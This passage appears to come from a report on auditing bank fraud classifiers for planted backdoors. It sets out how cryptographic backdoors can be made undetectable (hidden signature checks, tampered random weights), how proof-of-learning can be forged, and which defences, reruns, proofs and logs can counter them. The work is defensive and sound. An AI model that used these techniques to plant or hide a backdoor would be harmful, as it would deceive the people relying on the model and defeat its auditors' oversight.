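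Something similar could happen at a bank if a company that sells plants by subscription charges customers 42 euros a month at four in the morning. Its customers rarely report fraud, so the model learns to lower the fraud score for such payments. The resulting decision-tree leaves could be identical to those in the three-tree example.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on some assumption, and that an attacker can try to violate it:

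- Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned records look different inside the network.
- Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, which a hat is not.
- Some other defences assume that poisoned records do not improve the model's accuracy on clean data, which may be false if their labels are correct.
- Voting ensembles assume that the patterns a model needs are common enough to outnumber the attacker's records.

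The paper's own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. It defines a feature's strength as the effect of one more training example, *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), where *g*(*k*) is the model's average output for records with the feature when *k* training records have it. The assumption may hold for images with an artificial trigger, but in payment data a rare honest pattern, such as the plant subscription, could be just as strong.

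Fraud investigators can supply better assumptions because they know how payments arise. They can ask whether the pattern has a business reason, such as a subscription with a fixed price and billing time. They can also check whether the model treats similar cases alike, such as payments of 39 or 46 euros, or other merchants that bill at night. A sharp limit is harder to explain if it doesn't match any price or billing rule.

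Investigators can also check whether the payments are as safe as the model's scores imply. In the running example, 10% of the exempted payments are fraudulent, a hundred times the bank's average. If investigators can identify even half of these frauds from the card network's chargebacks, the low scores are wrong, whatever caused them. The auditor can then report an unapproved exemption without knowing whether anyone planted it, because proof of intent must come from outside the model.

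## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

Cryptographers have designed backdoors that, under widely accepted assumptions, no search, however good, can find in a reasonable time. Their proofs cover particular kinds of model and particular kinds of access an auditor might have to it. How far they apply to a fraud classifier depends on who trained it and what kind of model it is.

### A bank that outsources its loan classifier

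*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on its own held-out records and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has planted a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and it can sell this service to applicants.

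The exemption in the running example covers one fixed kind of payment. Snoogle's backdoor instead gives every rejected application a near-copy that the model approves, and finding that copy takes a secret. The definition uses three procedures:

- **Train**, the honest training procedure, takes the data and returns a model *h*.
- **Backdoor**, the malicious one, returns a model *h*′ and a secret called the backdoor key.
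- **Activate** takes any record *x* and the key, and returns a slightly changed record *x*′ that gets the opposite decision. With decisions written as 1 and −1, *h*′(*x*′) = −*h*′(*x*).

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test *A* that runs in a reasonable time, the difference

| Pr[*A* raises an alarm on *h*] − Pr[*A* raises an alarm on *h*′] |

is negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any similar fraction as the security parameter *n* (roughly, the length of the key) grows. A test that caught nearly all tampered models would therefore also raise an alarm on nearly all honest ones. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for every test with black-box access, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests with white-box access.

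### A digital signature inside the model

In a digital signature scheme, only the holder of a secret signing key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public verification key can check one. Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature check to an existing model. The modified model treats one part of each record as a message and another as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise it gives its original answer.

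Without the signing key, no efficient procedure can find even one record on which the modified model differs from the original. Planted frauds, segment tests and comparisons with an honest model therefore all fail, however many payments the auditor submits. The proof applies to any kind of model and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most of modern cryptography also assumes. The backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that a fraudster who buys ten doctored payments cannot work out from them how to make an eleventh.

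An auditor has a better chance of finding a backdoor once someone has used it. If a customer reports a doctored payment as fraud, the auditor can resubmit it to the model with small changes. Any change to the signed part makes the signature invalid, so the model gives its normal answer. If a model approves a fraudulent payment but flags it after a trivial change to any of several fields, the auditor has a strong reason to read the model's code.

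The researchers did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model. An auditor might notice a block of calculations that runs alongside the rest and almost never affects the result. The block contains the public verification key, which the auditor could use to find all past payments with a valid signature. In a neural network, the check would be harder to spot because some signature schemes fit into four ordinary-looking layers.

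A signature check would be difficult to hide in boosted trees. It combines hundreds of bits, while a tree six questions deep uses at most six answers for any one payment. A sum of such trees cannot even compute whether an odd number of seven yes-or-no fields are "yes". The check would almost certainly have to be in the code around the trees.

A payment may also have too little room for a signature. An amount below 1,000 euros has 100,000 possible values in cents, or about 17 bits. A fraudster cannot directly set the aggregated features. A free-text field such as an address would have enough room, if the model uses it as input.

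### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box proof concerns a training method called random Fourier features. It produces a small neural network of the form

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ_i *w*_i cos(2π(*g*_i · *x* + *b*_i)) )

Here *g*_i is a list of random numbers, one for each field of the record, and *b*_i is a random shift. To compute *g*_i · *x*, multiply each field by its number and add the results. The trainer draws the random numbers at the start and never adjusts them. The data determine only the weights *w*_i.

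A malicious trainer can use the right data and algorithm and tamper only with the random draw of the *g*_i. He chooses a secret list *s* and draws each *g*_i so that *g*_i · *s* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to a record then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, beyond any whole turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if *g* · *x* + *b* is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If *g* · *s* is 3.5, the total becomes 3.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. Since this happens to every term, the decision is reversed too. The list *s* is the backdoor key, and most of its entries can be zero, so the fraudster has to change only a few fields.

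The numbers look like an ordinary random draw to anyone who does not know *s*. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short distances in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe even quantum computers cannot solve those lattice problems efficiently, and they base new encryption methods on that belief.

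If they are right, an auditor gains nothing from having every weight, the training data and the random numbers used in training. Spectral signatures and similar filters must also fail. Repeating the training with the supplied random numbers would only reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple type of network, assuming it is hard to find a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables.

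This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature backdoor, because the key is the difference between a doctored record and the original. A fraudster who doctors a blocked payment and retries it may leave both versions in the bank's logs. An auditor who suspects that two records are such a pair could add the difference between them to other payments and see whether this also reverses the model's decisions on those.

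### Models that the proofs do not cover

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof applies only to networks with a single layer of random weights from a known distribution, and that the 2022 work did not test it on any real network. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) investigates whether the construction works as described and whether ordinary numerical software is enough to build it.

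Other researchers have extended the theory to larger networks:

- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can tell apart two that behave identically. It covers arbitrary neural networks, but this kind of obfuscation is still impractical.
- *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a stronger guarantee for deep networks, under which no test can detect the backdoor even with unlimited computing time.
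- *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also aims to extend cryptographic undetectability to modern networks.
- *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) considers protective as well as harmful uses.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a white-box proof for gradient-boosted trees. Their questions and leaf values come from the data, and the random numbers usually affect only which records and fields each tree may use. A malicious trainer therefore has less room to hide a secret, but nobody has proved that hiding one is impossible.

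The proofs also describe what happens as records get longer. If a fraud model reads only 30 fields, the lattice problem may be small enough for an auditor to solve by computer. A network that reads claim photos with thousands of pixels is closer to what the proofs assume.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who only falsifies labels cannot plant a rule with this kind of protection. The training program must learn the hidden rule from labelled examples, which it cannot do if the rule is too hard to learn. If it succeeds, anyone with as many such examples can run the same program and learn the rule too.

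Kaneko tested this on four language models. When the hidden rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attack and the reconstruction of the rule became more successful together. When the rule came from a problem that cryptographers consider hard, neither did better than chance.

An auditor would still need enough examples of triggered records, and the proof does not show how to get them. The proof does mean that an investigator who can only falsify labels cannot create a backdoor like those of Goldwasser and colleagues. Creating one requires control of the random numbers, the code or the model file.

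### Verified training, further training and added noise

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to deal with an undetectable backdoor. In the first, the trainer proves mathematically that he ran the agreed program on the agreed data. This is not enough if he also chose the random numbers used in training, so either the bank has to supply them or several parties have to generate them jointly, in a way that makes them truly random if at least one party is honest. Such proofs take much more computing than the training, and they work only if the bank already knows which program it wants. A bank that hires a vendor for its expertise usually leaves that choice to the vendor. The next section covers practical versions of this remedy.

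A bank could also train the model a little further on its own data to try to destroy the backdoor. For neural networks, the researchers show that an attacker can prevent this by putting three copies of the network side by side and adding a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one vote, so it never changes the result. Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error. Here the effect is always zero, so training leaves the network unchanged. An auditor who reads the network might notice the copies. It is an open question whether the random-features backdoor can also be made to survive further training.

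The remaining option is to add random noise to a payment several times and average the scores. If scores run from −1 to 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged scores of two payments *x* and *y* differ by at most

(*e*√2 ÷ σ) × distance between *x* and *y*

By this formula, noise about 15 times as large as the fraudster's change is enough to keep the score from moving by more than 0.25. That much noise could make the model useless. The bank also has to know roughly how large the change will be, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

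### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out a further weakness of adding noise. Noise tests only similar payments, and an attacker can exempt those too. For example, an exempted 42-euro payment to a garden centre at five in the morning would still be exempt if noise changed the amount by a euro.

The researchers give the example of a tax authority that uses an outside company's model to choose which filings to examine for fraud. The company could secretly favour certain people, or sell tax evaders a tiny change to their address that lets their filings avoid examination. The researchers propose running the model on random inputs far from the suspicious one, then using those outputs to work out the correct answer for the suspicious input.

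The idea comes from older work on unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with enough new values of *u*, the most common result is almost certainly correct. Corrupting the program's answer to 12 + 30 doesn't help an attacker, because the user hardly ever requests that sum.

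Goldwasser and colleagues adapt this to models in two main ways:

- If the correct output is close to a weighted sum of the fields, the defender picks two random records on a straight line with the one in question, asks the model about both and extends the line. After several repetitions, the defender takes the median. This requires no labelled data, but small errors in the model can grow in proportion to the number of fields.
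- If the correct answers are close to those of a shallow decision tree, the defender can rebuild the whole model. An accurate model must contain the strongest patterns in the correct answers, whatever else an attacker has added. The defender extracts those patterns and estimates their weights again from trusted labelled records.

Both methods work through queries alone and assume nothing about the suspect model beyond its accuracy, which the defender can check. However, they rely on the strong assumptions that the correct answers have the simple form and that the records are spread evenly over all possible values. Payment records are not spread evenly, and nobody knows whether real fraud follows such a simple rule.

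The guarantee concerns average accuracy, and fraud is rare, so a rebuilt model could meet it by approving every payment. The rebuilding method also needs the labels to be reliable, but an insider may have falsified them. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

### Conditions under which detection is possible

An auditor could also watch for a backdoor while the model is in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study whether a defender can tell if one particular record activates a backdoor. They define this as a game:

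1. The attacker chooses an honest model *f* and the distribution of records.
2. Chance picks one record from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker changes *f* so that its answer on the trigger is reversed, while its answers on at most a share ε of all records change.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random record, or the changed model with the trigger, and has to say which.

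With unlimited computing time, the defender can almost always win if ε is small compared with 1/*V*, where *V*, the VC dimension, is the largest number of records to which models of this kind can give every possible combination of answers. The defender trains many new models on small random samples of the suspect model's answers. These samples are unlikely to include any changed answers, so the new models tend to give the original answer on the trigger. If most of them disagree with the suspect model, the defender raises an alarm.

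In the running example, the exemption changes about 160 decisions in 100 million, so ε is 0.00016%. The method in the proof would then use samples of about 125,000 payments, and each sample would have an 18% chance of including a changed decision. But if the VC dimension were about 19,200, the number of leaves in the model described earlier, the proof would guarantee a correct verdict only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

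Single decision trees are much easier to defend if all records are equally likely. The defender only counts the questions a record passes through before it reaches a leaf. A leaf 30 questions deep contains about one record in a billion, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one record in a million would land that deep by chance. A change that affects very few records must involve a leaf that deep in either the original tree or the changed one.

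This check does not apply directly to boosted trees, where several shallow leaves can overlap to create an exemption. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks exist for other models whose output changes in steps, which would include boosted trees. The previous section's method of counting the training records in each overlapping region follows the same idea.

The same paper proves that, if obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists for models that can contain any program of reasonable size. Its proofs that defence is possible in other cases all assume a randomly chosen trigger, so they may not apply to an insider who picks a pattern to suit his own frauds.

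Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a statistical test of whether the training data are clean or someone has replaced part of them. They prove that if records can take infinitely many values, then for every detector there is some attack against which it does no better than guessing, even if it is given the training data and the exact distribution of clean data.

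If the number of possible records, *K*, is finite, a detector with an error rate of 10% needs a training set of roughly at least

1.3 × √(0.001 × *K*)

records. This applies even when clean and poisoned records hardly overlap. The minimum is about 60 records for a small dataset of flower measurements, but over a billion for the census data used in several of the experiments described earlier. For payments with 30 fields and ten possible values in each, it would be about 40 trillion, or 400,000 years' worth at the bank in the running example.

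The result does not rule out useful checks, because an auditor does not need a detector that works against every conceivable attack. But it does mean that every successful detector relies on some assumption about the attacker or the data, as Khaddaj and colleagues also argue. Pichler and colleagues add that most researchers tested their detectors only on tampered models and did not report how often the detectors raise false alarms on clean ones. An auditor should ask for the false-alarm rate before relying on a detector's alarm.

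### Auditing a model from an untrusted trainer

An auditor who inspects a model from an untrusted trainer and finds nothing can list the exemptions that the checks would have found, but cannot certify that the model has no backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses such a model has to accept this risk.

The risk is smaller for some models, such as boosted trees. If a constraint solver proves that a set of trees never passes a certain kind of payment, the proof holds no matter who trained them or how. The auditor must still check the surrounding code, where someone could hide a signature check. For a vendor's neural network, such as one that turns claim photos into numbers, inspection may never show whether it contains a backdoor.

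When a bank buys a model, it can require a type that a solver can check, or have people it trusts retrain the model using random numbers that the vendor did not choose. If the vendor refuses both, the auditor should state in the report that the conclusion depends on trusting the vendor.

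## Verifying the training run and the deployed model

Since no inspection of a finished model can rule out every backdoor, an auditor also needs to check how the bank produced it. The most direct way is to retrain the model from the same records, code and settings, and compare the result with the bank's version. If the auditor is not allowed to see the data or cannot afford to repeat the training, other methods can replace all or part of a rerun. The auditor then has to confirm that the live system uses the model that passed.

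### Freezing and repeating a training run

The preparation starts before the bank trains the model:

1. The bank makes a fixed copy of everything that goes into training and gives the auditor a fingerprint of it.
2. The bank and the auditor draw the random seed together.
3. The bank trains the model and hands over a fingerprint of the finished file.
4. The auditor trains a second model from the same copy, on a separate machine, with software from its official source instead of the bank's installation.
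5. The auditor compares the two models.

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing one label among 100 million produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The bank therefore cannot hand over a cleaned-up version of the data later undetected. If the rerun reproduces the bank's model, the auditor also knows that the model learned from the labels in the frozen copy.

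*Parameters*, part of LightGBM's documentation, describes several inputs besides the table of payments. A separate file can give each record a weight, so someone could cancel the influence of 200 frauds without changing the table. Another file can force the trees to test certain conditions first, which might help to isolate a planted pattern. LightGBM also merges settings from several places, with later ones overriding earlier ones, and some settings have two names. If a script sets `learning_rate` to 0.07 and `shrinkage_rate` to 0.12, the program uses 0.07. The auditor should therefore fingerprint these files and the final settings as well as the script.

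According to StableBoost, a small open-source project, shuffling the records changes how XGBoost groups values before it looks for questions, which leads to different trees even with the same seed. The file format can also matter. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that its trees treat entries left out of a compact "sparse" table as missing. Converting the table to an ordinary one may fill those entries with zeros, which the trees treat as real values.

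### Drawing the random seed

A trainer could try many seeds and keep the model he likes. Suppose each seed has a 10% chance of letting one particular borderline fraud through. If he tries 50 seeds, he has a 99.5% chance of finding one that works. If he needs a single seed to pass five such frauds, and the chances are independent, the probability falls to 0.05%. For boosted trees, choosing among seeds is therefore better suited to getting one large fraud through than to creating a lasting exemption. For the random-feature networks in the previous section, a trainer can plant a complete backdoor by controlling only the random numbers.

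Besides the joint draw mentioned in the previous section, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove he had drawn the random numbers correctly. In a simple joint draw, the bank and the auditor each choose a long random number and exchange fingerprints of their numbers. They then reveal the numbers and calculate the seed from both. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, so the seed is unpredictable if at least one of them chose at random. If the bank refuses to reveal its number or asks for a new draw, the auditor should record this, because repeated draws would again let the bank choose the seed.

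The seed has to be drawn after the bank freezes the data. Otherwise, a trainer who already knew the seed could try harmless-looking changes to the data, such as a new row order, until the model passed his payments.

The agreed seed must also control every random choice. LightGBM has separate seeds for sampling records, sampling features and other steps. Its main seed determines these unless they are set explicitly, so a trainer could accept the auditor's main seed and still choose the sampling seed himself.

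### When two runs match exactly

Computers round the results of most calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 gives 16,777,216 when the computer adds from left to right, because it rounds away each 1. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 16,777,218. Training programs add up millions of errors, often on several processor threads that finish in a different order each time. A tiny difference in a total can change which of two nearly tied questions the program chooses for a tree, and every later tree then corrects slightly different errors.

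LightGBM has a `deterministic` setting to prevent this. It is off by default and works only on ordinary processors, not graphics chips (GPUs). With the setting on, the same data and parameters should give the same model even with a different number of threads. The developers still expect differences between software versions, compilers and operating systems. They also recommend fixing the method of adding up errors, because the program otherwise tries two methods and uses the faster one on that machine. They describe differences between GPU runs as "normal and expected" and suggest using higher precision or an ordinary processor.

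XGBoost's developers give less consistent information. Their FAQ says results can differ slightly because of the order of addition, multithreading and the division of data among several machines. In the developer discussion *Model reproduciblility with histogram tree method*, one developer calls the histogram method "bit to bit reproducible" and names only the division of data as an open problem. The change log for XGBoost 1.5 describes its GPU algorithm as deterministic. A bank can find out which description fits its setup by training the same model twice.

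The auditor should use the same version of the training library as the bank. XGBoost's release notes *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)* report that training several models with random sampling in one session is now reproducible. If the bank used an older version, the auditor may have to repeat the whole session in the same order to reproduce one of the models.

If the two model files have the same fingerprint, the comparison is finished. If not, the difference may be a harmless detail such as a date, so the auditor can compare the trees one by one. The pattern of differences hints at their cause. A difference during training, such as a different label or rounded total, usually changes the first affected tree and all later ones. If someone instead edited tree 120 in the finished file, only that tree differs from the rerun.

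### How much a tolerance can hide

If the bank trained on a GPU or its old machines no longer exist, an exact match may be impossible, and the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept. The auditor can measure normal variation by training the model 20 times from the frozen copy, using the kinds of hardware and thread counts the bank might have used.

Suppose these 20 models disagree with each other on up to 1,000 of the year's 100 million decisions. Even with a tolerance of 1,000 changed decisions, or 0.001%, six exemptions like the one in the running example could go undetected, because each changes only about 160 decisions.

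The size of the differences is a better guide. If rounding never changes a payment's total by more than 0.05, the auditor can require every payment's total to match within 0.05. If the model flags payments at a fraud probability of 50% or higher, an insider could then keep only those frauds that would otherwise score between 50% and 51.2% from being flagged. The planted exemption lowers the total by about 4, so it would fail this check.

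A near-tie between two questions can change a few payments' scores by much more than 0.05 without tampering. The auditor should list those payments and check whether they have anything in common. Differences caused by near-ties should vary from one rerun to the next, but an exemption edited into the bank's file makes the same payments' scores differ from those in all 20 reruns.

### Faithful training on false labels

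An exact match between the rerun and the original model proves only that the stated inputs produced the model. It rules out a later edit to the file, a swapped model or an undocumented change to the settings. Because a rerun on falsified labels reproduces their effects, a match cannot show that the labels are true, which requires the checks on the training data described earlier. This limit also applies to every method below, including mathematical proofs, since a proof that a bank trained faithfully on its data is valid even if the data is poisoned.

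### Repeating part of the run

Retraining boosted trees is usually practical, often taking hours at most on a large server. Large neural networks can take weeks to retrain, so researchers have looked for ways to check a training run without repeating all of it.

Two or more firms could train the model independently. If they disagree, a referee finds the first step at which their results differ and repeats only that step. For boosted trees, each firm could save a fingerprint after every tree. The referee would need at most nine comparisons to find the first difference among 300 trees, and would then rebuild a single tree. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that this approach needs only one honest firm. But every firm sees the data, and all of them must set up their software to give identical results.

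*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) relies on checkpoints, which are copies of a neural network's weights saved at intervals during training. The trainer also records which data the network used between checkpoints, and in what order. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from checkpoint *W*_(i−1) and accepts the interval if

distance between the repeated result and the saved *W*_i ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance for differences in hardware and rounding. The original purpose was to let someone prove that they had done the work of training a model.

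Attackers can exploit both the tolerance and the unchecked intervals. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes how an attacker can forge a proof by altering the training records so that the steps between invented checkpoints appear valid. This requires the ability to modify the data, which an insider at a bank may well have. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes proofs that pass verification even though they contain steps no honest training could produce. A verifier that repeats ten randomly chosen intervals from a run of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing a single false one.

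*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines retraining with checks that take little enough compute to run on every interval. The verifier looks for unusual jumps in the model's error on test records and in the size of the weight changes. Another check can reveal whether the trainer used the stated data, because a network briefly does better on records it has just seen. The verifier then retrains only a few suspicious intervals. Together, the checks address all the attacks on proof-of-learning published by then.

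These methods are less useful for a typical fraud classifier, because the verifier needs the training records, and an auditor who has those can rerun the training of a boosted-tree model. A small set of added or altered records might also cause no visible jump in a large network's error.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A bank may be unable to show an auditor any customer records, or a vendor may want to keep its model secret. In either case, a zero-knowledge proof can convince the auditor that a given model is the result of running a given training program on a given dataset, without revealing anything else. The bank first gives the auditor commitments to the data and the model, which are fingerprints that also hide the contents.

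Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, developed the first such proof for XGBoost. Two of the researchers work at the bank JPMorgan. Their method does not repeat the training inside the proof, which would be too slow. It takes the finished trees and proves, for each one, that

- every record reaches the leaf that the bank claims,
- the number in each leaf follows from the errors of its records, and
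- every question in the tree was the best one available.

"Best" means that the question has the highest gain. If *G* is the sum of the errors in a group of records and *H* the sum of *p*(1 − *p*), the gain from splitting the group into a left and a right part is

½ [*G*_L² ÷ (*H*_L + λ) + *G*_R² ÷ (*H*_R + λ) − *G*² ÷ (*H* + λ)] − γ

where λ and γ are penalties that discourage small leaves and unhelpful questions. Take ten payments, four of them fraudulent, to which the model so far gives a fraud probability of 50%, and set both penalties to zero. A question that puts all four frauds and one legitimate payment on the left has a gain of 3.2. A question that puts two frauds and three legitimate payments on each side has a gain of 0. If someone replaced the better question with the worse one in the finished model, the proof would fail.

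The researchers measured how long it took to prove the training of 100 trees, each five questions deep, on one processor thread. The shorter times are for a fast local network and the longer ones for a slower, long-distance connection.

| Dataset | Records | Proving time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 19–32 minutes | 52 GB |
| Credit defaults | 30,001 | 22–38 minutes | 61 GB |
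| Forest cover | about 40,000 | 53–93 minutes | 154 GB |

The time rose in proportion to the number of trees but hardly changed between 10,000 and 40,000 records. The bank in the running example has 2,500 times as many records as the largest test, so these tests are too small to predict how long its proof would take. For random forests, which are simpler to prove, the same approach took 26 to 53 minutes with 64 trees and 262,144 records. An earlier system called Sparrow took 155 minutes, but anyone can check its proofs later, whereas only the auditor who takes part in a ZKBoost proof can be convinced by it.

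A bank could not use ZKBoost on its existing XGBoost model. Ordinary XGBoost can round numbers differently on different machines, so there is no single correct training run to prove. Melissaris and colleagues wrote a version that uses whole-number arithmetic and simpler formulas. Its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original on standard datasets about tumours, loan defaults, forests and incomes, but accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. One of the simpler formulas is a good approximation only for total scores between −2 and 2, and a fraud rate of 0.1% corresponds to −6.9, so a bank would have to test this version on its own data.

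The proof software can also contain gaps. Zero-knowledge proofs use arithmetic that wraps around at a very large number, as a clock does at twelve. In some earlier systems, a dishonest trainer could exploit this to make a smaller gain look larger. ZKBoost adds checks against this, which slow it down somewhat.

Melissaris and colleagues also mention a 2025 attack by Tan and others, in which the trainer biased a model by choosing its randomness but still had a valid proof. Melissaris and colleagues' version of XGBoost makes no random choices, so the attack doesn't affect it. A version that sampled records would need a jointly drawn seed to guard against it.

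Researchers have developed proofs for other models too. The first rigorous ones, in 2023, covered logistic regression. The zkDL system takes just under a second to prove each batch of 64 records for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. At one second per batch, proving a single pass through 100 million payments would take 18 days.

Proving the training run would take much longer for an insurer that adapts a language model to read claims. Xia and colleagues report that proving one training step takes two to four minutes on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a laptop can check its final proof in less than a fifth of a second.

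Some proofs are faster but establish less. *ZKPROV* (2025) takes about a second to link a language model to an approved dataset, but does not prove each step of the training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a finished model reaches a stated performance on inputs the auditor chooses. A classifier that exempts rare cases could easily pass such a test.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, which is meant to keep out even the machine's administrator. The processor takes a fingerprint of the program when it starts and signs a report containing it with a key the manufacturer built in. If the training program adds fingerprints of the data, settings and finished model to the report, the auditor can check the signature and see which inputs produced which model.

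This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof and works with ordinary training software. Xia and colleagues point out that the auditor has to trust the hardware vendor and the enclave's implementation. Researchers have repeatedly broken such protections, especially when they had physical access to the machine, so a bank's own data centre may not be the best place for the enclave. The auditor also has to read the program, because the hardware would run code containing a hidden exemption as written.

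| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Cost | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | The training software | One more training run | The frozen inputs produce the model |
| Refereed rerun | At least one of the firms | Two or more training runs | The agreed inputs produce the model |
| Checkpoints | The trainer, for intervals nobody repeats | Storage and part of a run | The intervals checked are plausible |
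| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the proof software | About 20 to 90 minutes for small boosted-tree models, far more for large networks | The committed data produces the model |
| Attested hardware | The chip maker and the enclave software | Usually a modest slowdown | The stated program ran and produced the model |

### Approvals, logs and provenance records

A rerun takes the frozen inputs as given. To find out who chose them, the auditor depends on the bank's controls around training.

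Two-person approval means nobody can put a change into use alone. It should cover database queries, feature code, weights, thresholds and allow-lists (lists of customers or merchants whose payments skip the usual checks) as well as the training code. It fails if the two people collude or if the second approves the change without reading it. An auditor can look for approvals that took only seconds and for pairs of employees who always approve each other's changes.

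An append-only log makes it hard to rewrite history. Each new entry includes the fingerprint of everything before it:

*h*_n = hash(*h*_(n−1), entry *n*)

If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint and all later ones change. An administrator could recalculate them all, so the bank should send the latest fingerprint to the auditor every day. The administrator could then no longer change older entries unnoticed, but could still leave an event unrecorded.

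A provenance record combines this information for one model. Under in-toto, an open framework for software supply chains, the person or machine responsible for each step signs a statement listing the fingerprints of the step's inputs and outputs. A separate signed plan defines the steps and who may carry them out. If the extraction step produced a dataset with fingerprint A but the training step used one with fingerprint B, someone changed the data in between.

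SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels for how far others can trust such a record. The first build level only requires the record to exist. The second requires the service that ran the job to sign it. The third also requires the service to keep its signing key away from the people who define the job. Otherwise, a data scientist could forge the record of his own training run.

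The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in 2025. The software computes a cryptographic hash of each file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so a live system can reject a model that was changed after signing. This check would catch changes made after release, like those alleged at Two Sigma, unless the person making them could also sign models or switch the check off. A valid signature does not show how the model behaves, so a model that was malicious when it was signed would still pass.

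Banerjee and Aarne recommend access controls, tamper-proof logs, programmes against insider threats and auditable records of where training data came from. They consider these defences "significantly underdeveloped" for the general-purpose models they study. A bank can protect a boosted-tree model more easily, because the whole training run can often fit on one machine.

### Matching the live system to the audited one

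The auditor can compare the fingerprint of the model file on every live server with that of the audited file. Banks often run several models at once, for instance to try a new one on 5% of payments or to have a fallback when the main one fails, so the auditor needs a list of all of them. A server may also still be running an older model that it loaded before someone replaced the file, so the auditor should ask for the fingerprint of the model in memory.

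The model is only one part of the decision. The auditor should also check that the feature code, the tables it uses (such as past fraud rates by merchant), the thresholds, the hand-written rules and the allow-lists match the audited versions. If an insider adds one garden centre to an allow-list, its payments go through regardless of the score the model gives them.

Replaying past decisions tests all these parts together. For this, the bank has to log the raw payment, the feature values, the score, the version of each component and the decision. The auditor then makes three comparisons:

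1. Recalculate the features from the raw payments and the customer's history at that time. A difference points to the live feature code or its tables.
2. Calculate the score from the logged features with the audited model. A difference suggests that another model was running.
3. Apply the approved thresholds, rules and allow-lists to the score. A different decision points to an unapproved exception.

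A computer can score payments quickly, so the auditor can replay all 100 million payments instead of a sample. Suppose the exemption in the running example is an entry on a live allow-list rather than part of the model. The audited model would flag about 160 of the 200 exempted frauds, but the log would show that the bank approved them. These payments would appear on the auditor's list of differences even if the auditor hadn't guessed the pattern. The auditor also has to compare the log with the payment ledger, because an insider might have kept the exempted payments out of the log.

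Some differences will have innocent causes. If the training data left a field blank but the live feature code writes a zero, XGBoost may send the payment down a different path in the tree. Rounding can also change the decision when a score is very close to the threshold. As with reruns, the auditor should start with the largest differences in score and look for payments that share a merchant, branch or time.

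A bank that retrains every day produces 365 models a year, and the auditor may not have time to rerun them all. Suppose an insider edits the model file on 30 of those days. If the auditor reruns the training for 35 days chosen at random, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one edited model. The bank has to keep the frozen inputs for every day, and the auditor should choose the days only after the models have gone live, so that the insider cannot avoid those days.

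## Telling tampering from error and drift

The checks described so far can reveal a weak spot, a group of frauds that the model passes far more often than others. Many weak spots have innocent causes, and an honest employee could lose their job over a premature report of sabotage. The auditor has to rule out innocent causes before looking for a culprit.

### Innocent causes of a weak spot

| Cause | Pattern it leaves | Observation that separates it from sabotage |
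|---|---|---|
| A new fraud method | Recall falls on recent frauds, often at other banks too | A model from before the fall also misses them |
| Late labels | The latest months seem to contain little fraud | The gap closes as disputes arrive, and nobody has changed a label from "fraud" to "legitimate" |
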